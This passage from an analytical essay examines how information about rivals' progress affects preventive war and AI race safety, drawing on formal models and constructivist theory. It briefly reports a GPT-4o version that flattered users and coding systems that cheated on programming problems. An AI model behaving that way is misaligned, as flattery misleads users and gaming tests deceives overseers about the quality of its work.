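In the example, A knows when the shift will come, but a real government has to guess when a rival's research will succeed. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), by the political scientists Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, models this problem for nuclear weapons. The balance of power shifts only when B has completed two stages of development, and in each period B has some chance of completing its current stage. A learns B's true stage in some periods and nothing in the others.

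Once A knows that B has reached the last stage, it faces the same decision as in the example, except that B may not finish in the coming period. With the numbers above and a rise to 0.80, A attacks if B's chance of finishing in that period is above about 32%, and otherwise lets the programme continue for now.

A government that would attack a last-stage programme therefore tolerates B's programme while it seems to be at an early stage. It attacks when it learns that B has reached the last stage, or when it has gone so long without news that it assumes B has. An earlier version of the work, *A Model of Arms Proliferation and Prevention*, matches these possibilities to historical cases. The Soviet Union built its bomb by 1949, sooner than the United States thought likely, and there was no war. Israel attacked reactors in Iraq and Syria that might have produced plutonium for weapons. In the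 1990s the United States prepared for war over Iraq's suspected programmes until inspectors found that they were rudimentary.

In this model, states attack when they learn that an AI system able to change the balance of power is close. A report that China was three months behind would alarm Washington far more if it also showed that such a system was only months away.

In Bas and Coe's model, better monitoring makes A less likely to attack B's programme while it is still in its first stage, which they call a mistaken war. But it also makes A more likely to catch B in the last stage and attack. Their formulas for two extreme cases show how much A's patience matters.

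Suppose that A attacks only when it has proof that B has reached the last stage, and that B then has a 30% chance of finishing in each period. If monitoring improves so that A learns B's stage in 50% of periods rather than 10%, the chance of war rises from about 19% to 54%. Now suppose instead that A attacks after a single period without news, and that B has a 20% chance of leaving the first stage in each period. The same improvement in monitoring lowers the chance of war slightly, from about 93% to 90%, because A waits when it learns that B is still far from success. In Bas and Coe's simulations, better monitoring generally raised the total chance of war and lowered the chance of a mistaken one.

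They also tested the model against 219 cases from the history of nuclear programmes, and Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* gives the results. The likelihood of a preventive attack was about 6% when estimates put success less than four years away, and 1.9% when they put it further off. Governments were also more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack when the estimate was under four years.

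This fits the model, but the evidence is thin. Those rates imply no more than about 13 attacks in the whole dataset, and even a programme that seemed close to success escaped attack about 94% of the time. Bas and Coe also had to rely mainly on American intelligence estimates, although the likely attacker was often another state. A government that already wants to attack may study a programme more closely and judge it more advanced, so its estimate would be partly a result of its hostility. The figures are therefore better evidence that attacks tend to follow alarming estimates than that the estimates caused them.

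### Whether a visible shift can be deterred

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), argue that transparency about power shifts should favour peace. They point out that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments that governments choose to make. If A can see an investment in time and would go to war to stop it, B has no reason to invest. In the worked example, if B openly prepared to rise to 0.80, A would attack and B would end up with 0.4. B could get the same 0.4 without paying for a programme by leaving the balance of power alone. A would then keep 0.6 instead of the 0.4 it expects from war, so it could reward B for holding back and still do better than by fighting.

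The danger returns when A can't see what B is doing. B could get about 0.67 by completing its rise in secret, so A can't assume that B has no programme just because none is visible. In Debs and Monteiro's model, A therefore sometimes attacks on suspicion alone, including when B isn't arming. They illustrate this with the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. They also find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against rivals that aren't arming.

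These results differ from Bas and Coe's because the two models make different assumptions about what A reacts to. In Bas and Coe's model, when there is no deal, A responds to how far B has got, regardless of whether B is still trying. B therefore loses nothing by trying, so it always does. In Debs and Monteiro's model, A responds to the attempt itself, so B can avoid war by not making one. The difference suggests that information about restraint is safer to share than information about progress. A government has a reason to leave a rival alone if it sees evidence that the rival has not begun a dangerous project, but if the project is nearly finished, it has a reason to act before it is complete.

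A deadline may also lead to a bargain. In a separate theory of nonproliferation deals, Bas and Coe find that states can make a deal only if costly conflict would otherwise occur. Deals are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or when the other side believes it is nearing success, and less likely in between. A late deal is backed by the threat of immediate conflict, but it has to offer the rising state more. A state that expects a generous late offer will turn down an early one and continue its programme. News that a rival is close to success can therefore lead governments to negotiate as well as to fight, and a deal may reward the rival for having come so close.

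The nuclear record only partly supports the hope that visibility prevents attacks. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* examines strikes on nuclear facilities, and many of the targeted programmes were officially peaceful and under international inspection. Inspectors can confirm what a site is doing now, but the attackers feared what its owner would do later, which inspectors can't guarantee.

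Iran is a difficult recent test. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) describes the fighting of 2023 to 2025 as the first regional conflict in which Iran was a threshold state, able to build nuclear weapons quickly but not having done so. In theory, this position could deter Iran's enemies, because an attack might provoke it into building a bomb, or it could invite a preventive attack. International inspectors had published reports on Iran's uranium enrichment for years, and in March 2025 the US director of national intelligence told Congress that Iran was not building a weapon. Israel and the United States still attacked its nuclear sites in June, while Washington and Tehran were holding talks.

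Debs and Monteiro's argument is compatible with this case, because Iran was only partly transparent. It had restricted inspections since 2021 and could have taken the last steps towards a weapon in secret. A realist would answer that the attackers knew how few steps remained, which was what mattered to them. The realist reading seems stronger, since more inspection could have shown that Iran had not yet decided to build a bomb, but not that it never would. Openness is most reassuring when a state is still far from being able to build a weapon, because others would have time to respond if it changed its mind.

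The aftermath also counts against the assumption in Bas and Coe's model that war ends the programme for good. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. In May, Slattery, Landay and Banco reported for Reuters that American analysts still thought Iran would need up to a year to build a weapon, the same estimate as after the first attack. A preventive war is worth much less to the attacker if it has to be repeated, and a government that understood this in advance would have less reason to start one.

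### How far the argument carries over to AI

An AI build-up is harder to deter than a nuclear one. A government can threaten war over a secret enrichment plant but hardly over every large commercial data centre, even though a rival could use the same computers for a military project. Much AI progress also comes from better algorithms, which outsiders can't monitor as inspectors monitor uranium. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that it makes sense to treat the outcome of such a race as a bargain over shares, because the winner may suddenly gain a great deal of power.

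Two governments could try to bargain over the source of the power, for example by limiting computing capacity. Fearon uses the Soviet demand for Finnish territory in 1939 to show why this is hard. The land would have strengthened the Soviet position in a later war, so giving it up would have made the next demand harder to refuse. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded. Beijing would have a similar worry if Washington asked it to give up some of its chips. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might one day let countries make binding commitments, which would solve the underlying problem, but AGI would come too late to help with the race to build it.

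The main obstacle to preventive war between the United States and China is that both have nuclear weapons. If war cost each side 0.25 in the worked example instead of 0.1, no increase in B's chance of winning would make A attack. But if A expected B's AI to neutralise A's nuclear weapons, so that B could later win for certain and at no cost to itself, A could expect nothing from the future. Peace would then be worth only 0.05 to A, and it would attack even if war today cost it 0.4.

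Much therefore depends on whether governments believe that AI could make a disarming strike possible. Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. If he is right and both governments know it, either can learn that the other is ahead without fearing for its survival. But Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a disarming strike could make leaders quick to act in a crisis, and a government could not easily disprove those fears without revealing how it hides and protects its weapons.

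## Race models: when learning that a rival is close makes developers cut safety

Nuclear weapons may deter a government from attacking a rival that is about to overtake it, but the government can still rush its own AI development by starting training runs sooner, shortening tests and deploying unfinished systems. Economists and political scientists have built formal models of such races, and in all of them the danger is an accident rather than a war. They use the models to work out when competitors give up safety for speed, and how those choices change as competitors learn more about each other.

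### A race in which the highest score wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model, which later authors have built on, of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between zero and some maximum, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

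A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its enmity. At enmity 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. The model also depends on the capability range, the highest capability that a team can draw. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score. With a range of 3, a strong team can be too far ahead for a rival to catch up this way, but with a range of 0.5, any team can overtake any other by dropping enough precautions.

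The paper looks for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. The calculations are short for two teams.

Suppose that neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both choose the same safety level s, and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε divided by the range. Winning instead of losing is worth s × enmity, because the team gets s instead of s × (1 − enmity). But half the time it would have won anyway, and then it has only added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

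s = range ÷ (2 × enmity),

and teams take every precaution if this comes to more than 1. With a range of 3 and enmity of 1 it comes to 1.5, so there is no risk at all.

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rival's. It wins whenever the rival is weaker, which happens with probability x ÷ range. A strong team will probably win anyway, so it has little reason to gamble, whereas a weak team wins only against an even weaker one. Cutting safety also overtakes more rivals than before, because stronger teams take more precautions and this bunches the scores together. The balance becomes

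enmity × s = x × (1 − s′),

where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is s = x ÷ (1 + enmity), again up to a maximum of 1. With a range of 3 and enmity of 1, a team takes every precaution if its capability is at least 2. The danger comes from races in which both teams fall below 2. That happens in four races out of nine, and the winner then causes a disaster a third of the time on average, so the overall risk is about 15%.

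If both teams know both capabilities, the leader has to keep its safety low enough that the follower won't try to overtake. To win, the follower would have to set its safety just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety and Δ is the capability gap. Its AI would then work with probability s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, its expected payoff is s × (1 − enmity). It prefers defeat as long as s is no more than Δ ÷ enmity, so the leader sets s at that level, up to a maximum of 1. With a capability range of 3 and enmity of 1, the leader takes risks whenever the gap is below 1. This happens in five races out of nine, and the average risk in those races is just over half, so the overall risk is about 30%.

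The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, range 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Enmity 0.5, range 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| Enmity 1, range 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| Enmity 0.5, range 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues call the general pattern an information hazard, Bostrom's term for harm that comes from true knowledge. Ignorance is the safest state in every row, but it is hardly an option for governments today. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that teams were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build or which route would work. Developers now test their own models constantly, so the realistic comparison is between private and public information, and private information is not always safer.

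### What a particular disclosure does

The percentages in the table are averages over many possible races, but a real government would be disclosing one particular capability gap. For a range of 3 and enmity of 1, we can compare the case where each side knows only its own capability with the case where each knows both.

| Leader's and follower's capability | Risk with private information | Risk with public information |
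|---|---|---|
| 2.5 and 2.3 | 0% | 80% |
| 1.2 and 1.0 | 40% | 80% |
| 1.2 and 0.1 | 40% | 0% |

Openness can make a leading developer more or less careful, depending on what it reveals. A strong leader that doesn't know about its equally strong rival takes every precaution, but becomes reckless once it finds out. A weak leader that is far ahead of an even weaker rival skimps on safety because it wrongly fears that the rival is close, and learning the truth lets it slow down.

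To apply this to a lead measured in months, we need to know how long safety precautions would delay a laboratory. Suppose that taking every precaution would delay it by six months. A lead of seven months, which is Epoch AI's average estimate for American models, is then a gap of about 1.2, and the leader can take every precaution and stay ahead. A lead of three months is a gap of 0.5. At enmity 1, the leader would then take only half the precautions and run a 50% risk of disaster. If two governments both believed the lead was seven months, learning that it was really three would make their race much more dangerous. But if taking every precaution caused a delay of only three months, the same news would do no harm.

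Enmity matters just as much. At enmity 0.5, a leader with a three-month lead would take every precaution even if they cost six months, because the follower would have less to gain from overtaking it. Lower enmity also raises safety more in an open race than in a secret one. Halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 doubles the safety level in an open race (up to the maximum) but raises it by only a third in a secret one. This is why the last two rows of the first table differ. When the range is 0.5, openness and secrecy are equally dangerous between bitter enemies, but openness becomes safer once enmity falls.

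Even when enmity is as low as 0.5, public information remains about twice as dangerous as private information if the range is 3. Private information is dangerous only when both teams are weak, which a wide range makes unlikely. But a wide range does less to prevent the teams from being close together, which is when public information is dangerous.

A race between two countries may involve more than two developers. With five teams, a range of 3 and enmity of 1, the risk is 40% with no information, 50% with private information and 54% with public information. Openness between governments would then make little difference, because competition among so many teams would already be dangerous. Reducing the number of competitors might help more, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge.

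### Adding luck

In the 2013 model, a team that is ahead by a hair always wins, but research is less predictable than that. Emery-Xu and colleagues generalise the model to two states whose performance affects their chances without settling the result. The chance that state i beats state j is

e^(m × kᵢ) ÷ (e^(m × kᵢ) + e^(m × kⱼ)),

where k is a state's capability minus its safety, and e is the mathematical constant of about 2.718. The parameter m is decisiveness, or how far a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At zero decisiveness the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.2 wins about 60% of the time when decisiveness is 2, 77% when it is 6 and 98% when it is 20. As decisiveness grows without limit, the results become those of the 2013 model.

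Two states that know they are exactly level show the effect of luck most clearly. If one of them lowers its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by ε × m ÷ 4. As before, winning instead of losing is worth s × enmity, and the added risk costs it ε ÷ 2. These balance when

s = 2 ÷ (m × enmity).

At enmity 0.9, both states take every precaution when decisiveness is 2, because cutting safety would gain them so little. When decisiveness is 6, their safety falls to 0.37 and the risk of disaster is 63%. The risk is 89% when decisiveness is 20.

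News of parity is therefore dangerous mainly when small leads matter, while news of a wide gap still reduces risk. Whether openness is safer overall depends on which effect is larger. For a range of 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues calculate that public information is riskier than private information when decisiveness is above about 6, and safer below that. As luck matters more, states that know they are level raise their safety quickly, while states that are guessing about their rivals do so more slowly because they expect a larger gap.

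Even above a decisiveness of 6, the case for secrecy is weak at these values. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for the limit where luck disappears give a risk of about 49.5% for both public and private information. Openness therefore becomes riskier than secrecy at a decisiveness of about 6, but the difference disappears as luck does. The difference is much larger at a range of 3 and enmity of 1, where openness doubles the risk in the limit. No one has measured any of these numbers for AI, so a government cannot use 6 as a threshold for deciding what to disclose.

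Governments might still be able to tell whether decisiveness is rising. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low in a new field, where a team can spend heavily and make no progress, and high in the last stages of development, when everyone knows what remains to be done. They fit the model to earlier technology races, including those for missiles and the first satellites. If they are right, parity is most dangerous near the end of a race. Two states that learn they are level while superintelligence still seems decades away have little reason to cut safety, but if they learn this in what they believe is the final year, both might abandon their tests.

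In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues thought that AI had not reached this stage, and they warned that hype about rapid progress could itself make a race more dangerous. They cited experts who expected human-level AI to take decades. Forecasts have since become much shorter, and progress has come largely from using more computing power and data, which turns resources into results fairly predictably. Both changes suggest that decisiveness is higher, at least in the view of the people running the race. States' beliefs about decisiveness also matter separately from what they know about each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a state that thinks luck will decide the race may still cut safety if it believes its rival thinks otherwise. Two governments could usefully compare their views on how predictable AI research is without revealing what their best models can do.

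### Accidents by the loser, and dangerous laggards

The model so far assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, which is unrealistic for AI because a laboratory in second place can still release a dangerous system. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore count the loser's safety too, giving it up to the same weight as the winner's. This raises the risk under all three kinds of information, because each state now gets only part of the benefit of its own care. In the no-information case with enmity at 0.9, equal weighting reduces the safety formula's value to 55% of what it was.

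In a preliminary draft, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) question whether parity is the most dangerous position. In their model, competitors learn more about the technology over many periods, and in each period they decide whether to deploy what they have or wait until they understand it better. When enmity is moderate, or the laggard is very weak, the laggard waits, and catching up raises the risk. But when enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on a technology it doesn't understand, and catching up lowers the risk. They compare this laggard to a runner who is too far behind to win honestly but close enough to win by cheating.

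This changes the expected effect of revealing a medium-sized gap. In the 2013 model, a laggard that learns it is behind never overtakes, and a larger gap always makes the race safer. In Stafford and colleagues' model, such a laggard may be the most reckless competitor, and sharing technology with it could lower the risk of an accident. Sharing would help in the situation where the leader regards its rival's success as a catastrophe, but such a leader is unlikely to share.

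In their model, sharing safety techniques can also raise the total risk if the improvement in safety is small. States respond to safer technology by deploying more powerful versions that they would otherwise have left alone, just as better brakes might encourage people to drive faster. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements always lower the risk. States reach that point sooner when enmity is high, because bitter rivals were already prepared to deploy dangerous versions.

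In all three models, competitors choose a safety level or a moment to deploy, but they can't agree to slow down on condition that the other side does too. If they could, information would also help each side check whether the other was cheating. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models rival firms, finds that mutual restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest progress for a time. Openness about capabilities may therefore be necessary for an agreement to hold, even if it is harmful in a race without one.

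### When a safety warning is also news of progress

A mention of red teaming, or a warning that an AI can find serious flaws in widely used software, hints that the developer has a very capable model. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, studies such warnings in a race model of two competing laboratories, opening with the example of Anthropic's warning about its Claude Mythos Preview model. Earlier race models, including Biais, Landier and Vives (2026), take what rivals can observe as given, whereas Ding lets the laboratory decide whether to issue a warning.

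In this model, laboratory A finds proof of a danger and knows whether its own research is advanced or ordinary. It can stay silent or publish a warning, which lets defenders repair the affected systems. The warning proves that the danger is real but does not directly show how advanced A is. Laboratory B sees the warning and either keeps to its schedule or accelerates. Knowing that the danger is real makes rushing look riskier to B, but rushing also looks more worthwhile if A is advanced and B could still catch up.

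| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| q | The chance that a laboratory that finds a danger is advanced | 0.6 |
| u | How likely B must think it is that A is advanced before accelerating pays | 0.4 |
| K_L | What an ordinary A loses if B accelerates | 1 |
| K_H | What an advanced A loses if B accelerates | 2 |
| b | What A gains from reporting, through better defences and any outside reward | 1 |

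If every laboratory that found a danger reported it, 60% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories. That is above B's threshold of 40%, so B would accelerate every time. But advanced laboratories lose more when B accelerates, so a larger share of them stay silent. Let x be the share of warnings that lead B to accelerate. Preparing a warning takes effort, which varies from case to case, with every value between zero and some high maximum equally likely. A reports when this effort is less than b − K × x. Advanced laboratories therefore report at a rate proportional to 1 − 2x, and ordinary ones at a rate proportional to 1 − x.

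B can't always accelerate in equilibrium, because that would silence the advanced laboratories and leave it nothing to chase. Nor can it never accelerate, because then advanced laboratories would report as often as ordinary ones and B would want to chase them. The two sides settle where exactly 40% of warnings come from advanced laboratories and B is indifferent. Advanced laboratories make up 60% of those that find a danger, so they must report only four-ninths as often as ordinary ones:

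(1 − 2x) ÷ (1 − x) = 4/9.

This gives x = 5/14, so about 36% of warnings trigger acceleration. Ding's general formula is x = b ÷ b†, where

b† = K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) ÷ (q − u),

which is 2.8 with these values.

If the benefit of reporting doubles to 2, the share of warnings that lead B to accelerate doubles to about 71%. A laboratory that gains twice as much from reporting will accept twice the expected loss from a rival's pursuit, so B has to respond to a warning this way twice as often to keep advanced laboratories reporting at four-ninths of the ordinary rate. The number of warnings also doubles, so accelerations become four times as common. Advanced laboratories still send 40% of warnings, so an official who checked only the content of the warnings would not notice that the race had intensified. Once the benefit reaches 2.8, B accelerates after every warning.

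At a benefit of exactly 1, there is also an equilibrium in which no laboratory reports anything, because each expects B to treat any warning as proof of an advanced project and accelerate at once. Ding argues that this silence is fragile, because ordinary laboratories have more to gain from breaking it and B should realise that. The equilibrium still illustrates how laboratories across an industry could come to withhold their safety findings.

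Warnings can make everyone safer even if they speed up the race. Ding shows that they must do so when a laboratory's only reason for speaking is to avoid an accident that would hurt it too, because it would not accept being chased unless the better defences were worth more. Outside rewards, such as subsidies or good publicity, remove this guarantee. In one of Ding's examples, a warning lowers the chance of an accident by three percentage points and an acceleration raises it by four. With the numbers above, each warning lowers the risk by about 1.6 points overall when the benefit is 1, but by only about 0.14 points if a subsidy raises the benefit to 2. Even if the subsidy doubled the number of warnings, the total safety gain would fall by more than four-fifths.

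A confidential channel works better. Suppose A can also report to defenders without B finding out, for a benefit of 0.9 instead of 1. Some advanced laboratories switch to it, and the share of public warnings that trigger acceleration falls from 36% to 5%.

Ding models firms, and this remedy is harder to apply between states. A danger that threatens two countries has defenders in both, so the rival government may need the warning. Washington could hardly tell Beijing how to protect its power grid from a new kind of AI attack without revealing that American AI had reached that level. In the model, this matters less in two cases. If A's lead were so large that B had no hope of catching up, the warning would discourage B instead of spurring it on. And if few dangers came from advanced projects (q below u), B would never accelerate in response to a warning. Notices about ordinary malfunctions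 are probably closer to the second case than warnings about a new ability are, and so are safer for rival governments to exchange.

### Whether developers really cut corners

All these models assume that competitors are willing to trade safety for speed. Brundage's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues gives evidence that AI companies already do. In 2025, outside experts typically had a few days to a few weeks to test a new model before its release, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all stated in their policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Companies also expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years, although RAND researchers had found that the companies were years away from being able to keep out sophisticated state hackers.

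Brundage considers whether tests became shorter because companies had become better at testing. He argues that companies would then have fixed more of the faults they knew about, or could easily have found, before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and widely used coding systems cheated on programming problems. This is reasonable evidence that companies were releasing models too early, but weaker evidence that rivalry was the cause, since customers and investors also reward early releases. The policies are stronger evidence of rivalry's role because they list competitors' behaviour as a reason to lower standards, but permission to relax safeguards doesn't show that a company has relaxed them.

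More recent evidence suggests that news of a rival's progress can quickly change a developer's plans. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting a dedicated effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. The race models predict this reaction to news of a close rival. However, OpenAI was redirecting effort towards a mathematical problem, which did not require skipping safety tests.

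In September 2026 the heads of rival AI companies publicly called for restraint. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the industry's competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely. People can consistently want everyone to slow down but refuse to go first. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) has a model in which firms in a large enough market race towards AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. But the calls for restraint are only weak evidence for such models, because a company that is ahead could also benefit from rules that hold back its competitors.

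*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyses the choices of 338 participants who played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback after winning or tying, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

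Both hypotheses that the researchers registered in advance failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The most robust pattern the researchers found when they then looked further was that players tended to choose unsafe development after their opponent had just done so. They also report that players who fell behind took more risks, but this finding is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis, and it applied when both players had chosen safe development in the previous round. Being ahead did not make players more careful if they had just made an unsafe choice.

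The experiment is a limited test of the race models. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas in the models a disaster hurts everyone. Players could always see their opponent's position, so the results don't show how they would have behaved without that information. And members of the public playing for small stakes may not behave like laboratory directors or ministers.

If the main pattern holds up, though, it matters for what rivals should tell each other. Players responded more reliably to how carefully their opponent was behaving than to how far ahead or behind they were. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, competitors can know each other's capabilities but must infer each other's safety levels from the equilibrium. Real developers may assume the worst about a rival's safety. A laboratory that could show it was still running its full set of tests might remove a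 rival's excuse for dropping its own, without revealing how close the two were. Evidence that it had stopped testing would probably have the opposite effect.

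## The constructivist case that the relationship decides what information means

The race models show that a developer cuts safety further when its rival's victory would hurt it more, but they take this enmity as given. They don't explain why a Chinese victory should hurt the United States more than a British one. Constructivists try to explain it by arguing that governments come to see each other as friends or enemies through their past dealings, and that this history decides how each reads what the other discloses. If so, nobody can tell from the content of a disclosure alone whether it will calm a rival or frighten it.

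### British and North Korean weapons

Alexander Wendt, probably the best-known constructivist in international relations, agrees with realists that no authority stands above states, that states can hurt each other, and that they can't be certain of each other's intentions. But *Anarchy is what States Make of it* (Wendt, 1992) argues that these facts don't force states to compete for power. He thinks that states compete because past treatment has taught them to distrust each other, and that different treatment could have taught them something else.

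Wendt's most famous example comes from *Constructing International Politics* (1995), a reply to Mearsheimer. He argues that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones, because Britain is a friend and North Korea is not. Anyone who only counted warheads would expect the reverse. In his account, shared knowledge gives the warheads their meaning. The American and British governments expect to settle their disputes without war, each knows that the other expects this, and both act on it.

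Early nuclear history roughly supports Wendt. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and a few months later President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. Britain's first test in 1952 caused no such alarm, and in 1958 the two allies agreed to exchange information about weapon design. But the relationship may not be the only reason for the different reactions, because the Soviet Union also had a huge army in Europe and Britain had no means of challenging American power. And although Americans did not fear a British bomb, American law kept nuclear secrets from Britain for years after 1946.

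Suppose Britain and China each gave Washington the same report about AI, backed by the same evidence. It shows that the sender's best model is three months behind the best American one and can find serious flaws in the software that runs power grids. American officials would probably ask the British for a list of the flaws and suggest testing the model together. If the report came from China, they would have to consider that China might use the flaws in a war, that the true gap might be smaller, and that it had a hidden reason for telling them.

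The race models also imply that American developers would be less tempted to skimp on safety if their close rival were British. But friendship with Britain wouldn't make a British AI that escaped human control less dangerous to Americans than a Chinese one. Wendt stresses that people can suffer for mistaken beliefs about the world, and gives the example of Montezuma, who thought the Spanish were gods.

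In *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), Wendt distinguishes three roles that states can play towards each other and names the resulting cultures after the philosophers Hobbes, Locke and Kant.

| Role | What each state takes for granted | How it would probably read news that the other is three months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy (Hobbesian) | The other would destroy or conquer it if it could | As a threat to its survival |
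| Rival (Lockean) | The other accepts its right to exist but may use force in a dispute | As a loss of advantage, to weigh against trade and other goals |
| Friend (Kantian) | They settle disputes without war and help each other if attacked | As a chance to work together |

The United States and China mostly behave as rivals in this sense. They trade, keep embassies in each other's capitals and do not try to abolish each other. The belief that superintelligence would be decisive could change this, because a rival that will soon be able to eliminate a state looks to that state much like an enemy. Patell and Guest discuss a US promise not to threaten other states' survival, which amounts to a promise to remain a rival.

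### How a disclosure can make an enemy look worse

Wendt explains how these roles develop by imagining two parties that have never met. One makes a gesture, such as laying down its arms or advancing. The other has to guess what the gesture means from what it can see and from what it would mean by the same gesture. It then responds, and each now has some idea of what to expect next time. If aliens arrived in a thousand spaceships and destroyed New York, people would treat them as enemies. If one ship arrived with what seemed to be a peaceful message, people would probably try to send a reassuring one back. After enough rounds, both sides settle into their roles.

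People tend to judge a gesture by what they would mean by it, and this could cause trouble with AI. If American officials would publish poor test results only to hide a better model, they will suspect China of doing the same.

Washington and Beijing also have a history with each other. Once a government sees another as an enemy, it can interpret almost any news to fit that view. In a 1962 study, the political scientist Ole Holsti found that John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state for most of the 1950s, tended to attribute friendly Soviet behaviour to weakness rather than good faith. Soviet concessions therefore did little to improve his opinion of Soviet aims.

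Evidence of restraint in AI could also fail to reassure. Suppose China shows the United States that it has halted a large training run. A US official who already trusts China would see restraint, but one who doesn't may conclude that China ran out of chips or moved the run to a secret site, and may ask to inspect other data centres. China might refuse because it fears spying. The official would then take the refusal as proof that the first disclosure was a trick, and the disclosure would have damaged the relationship.

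Constructivism therefore gives no general reason for optimism. Wendt describes his approach as neutral between conflict and cooperation, like game theory, and says that it "does not predict peace". He also accepts that some relationships are too rigid for any policy to change.

### Whether repeated exchange can change what states want

Keohane and others explain how repeated dealings can make cooperation worthwhile for states whose aims stay the same. Wendt thinks the aims can also change. A state that cooperates for long enough may begin to count its partner's security among its own interests, and it would then keep cooperating even when it could gain by cheating.

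He sees two obstacles. The process is slow, and it rarely starts between states that regard each other as enemies, because each is too worried about the other's gains to accept the risks of cooperating. Grieco made much the same point about relative gains. The states that most need to change their relationship are therefore the least likely to do so by accident. The slowness is a serious problem with AI, since the gap between rivals could change within months.

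A government can also try to change the relationship, and Wendt describes Mikhail Gorbachev's foreign policy as an example with four stages. First, agreement within the Soviet Union about its role in the world broke down, partly because the country could not keep up with the West and partly because Western governments had promised not to invade. Soviet leaders then re-examined the belief that capitalist and socialist states must be enemies, and recognised that their own aggression had helped keep the conflict going. They next took costly steps that the West could hardly ignore, such as withdrawing from Afghanistan and cutting forces by more than the other side did. The last stage depended on the West, because a government soon stops making one-sided concessions if the other side does not reward them.

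An AI version of the third stage might be a unilateral, verifiable pause in training the most capable models. However, Gorbachev could take risks because nuclear weapons still protected the Soviet Union, as Mearsheimer pointed out and Wendt accepts. A pause would be riskier for a government that expects AI to neutralise its nuclear weapons. Official thinking in Washington and Beijing has also not broken down as Soviet doctrine did in the 1980s, although a serious AI accident could change that.

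### Experts who share a theory

Governments often don't know what they want from a technical negotiation until somebody explains the problem to them. Peter Haas (1992) studies the experts who do this in his introduction to a collection on epistemic communities. He defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a practical project. When such experts advise several governments, those governments may come to understand a problem in the same way and adopt compatible policies.

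These experts provide a kind of information that most arguments about sharing don't consider. Haas points out that it concerns how something works and what is likely to follow from an action, rather than guesses about other states' intentions. It could help with questions about AI that no government can answer by opening its files, such as whether developers could keep control of a superintelligence. American and Chinese researchers who worked on such a question together might produce knowledge that neither country had before. A community of this kind could form, for example, through unofficial dialogues between the two countries' experts.

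Haas recognises that power limits what experts can achieve. In the same collection, John Ikenberry's study of the economists who planned the post-war economy suggests that they could reach agreement only in areas away from the main political fights. AI, by contrast, is now at the centre of American and Chinese politics. Experts can also agree on something harmful. Haas refers to Van Evera's work on the "cult of the offensive", the faith in attack that was common among European soldiers before 1914. If American and Chinese experts convinced their governments that the first state to build superintelligence would rule the world, this shared understanding would make war more likely.

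### How arms control reached Moscow

Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), which covers the case most relevant to AI, traces how the idea of nuclear arms control spread from American experts to the Soviet government. Nobody had experience of a nuclear war, so leaders depended on theories about how one might begin. Around 1960, strategists and scientists at places such as RAND, Harvard and MIT argued that the greatest danger was each side's fear that the other would strike first. They concluded that missile defences could make war more likely. A state with good defences might hope to destroy most of its enemy's missiles and then shoot down the few that survived. Its enemy, knowing this, might strike first.

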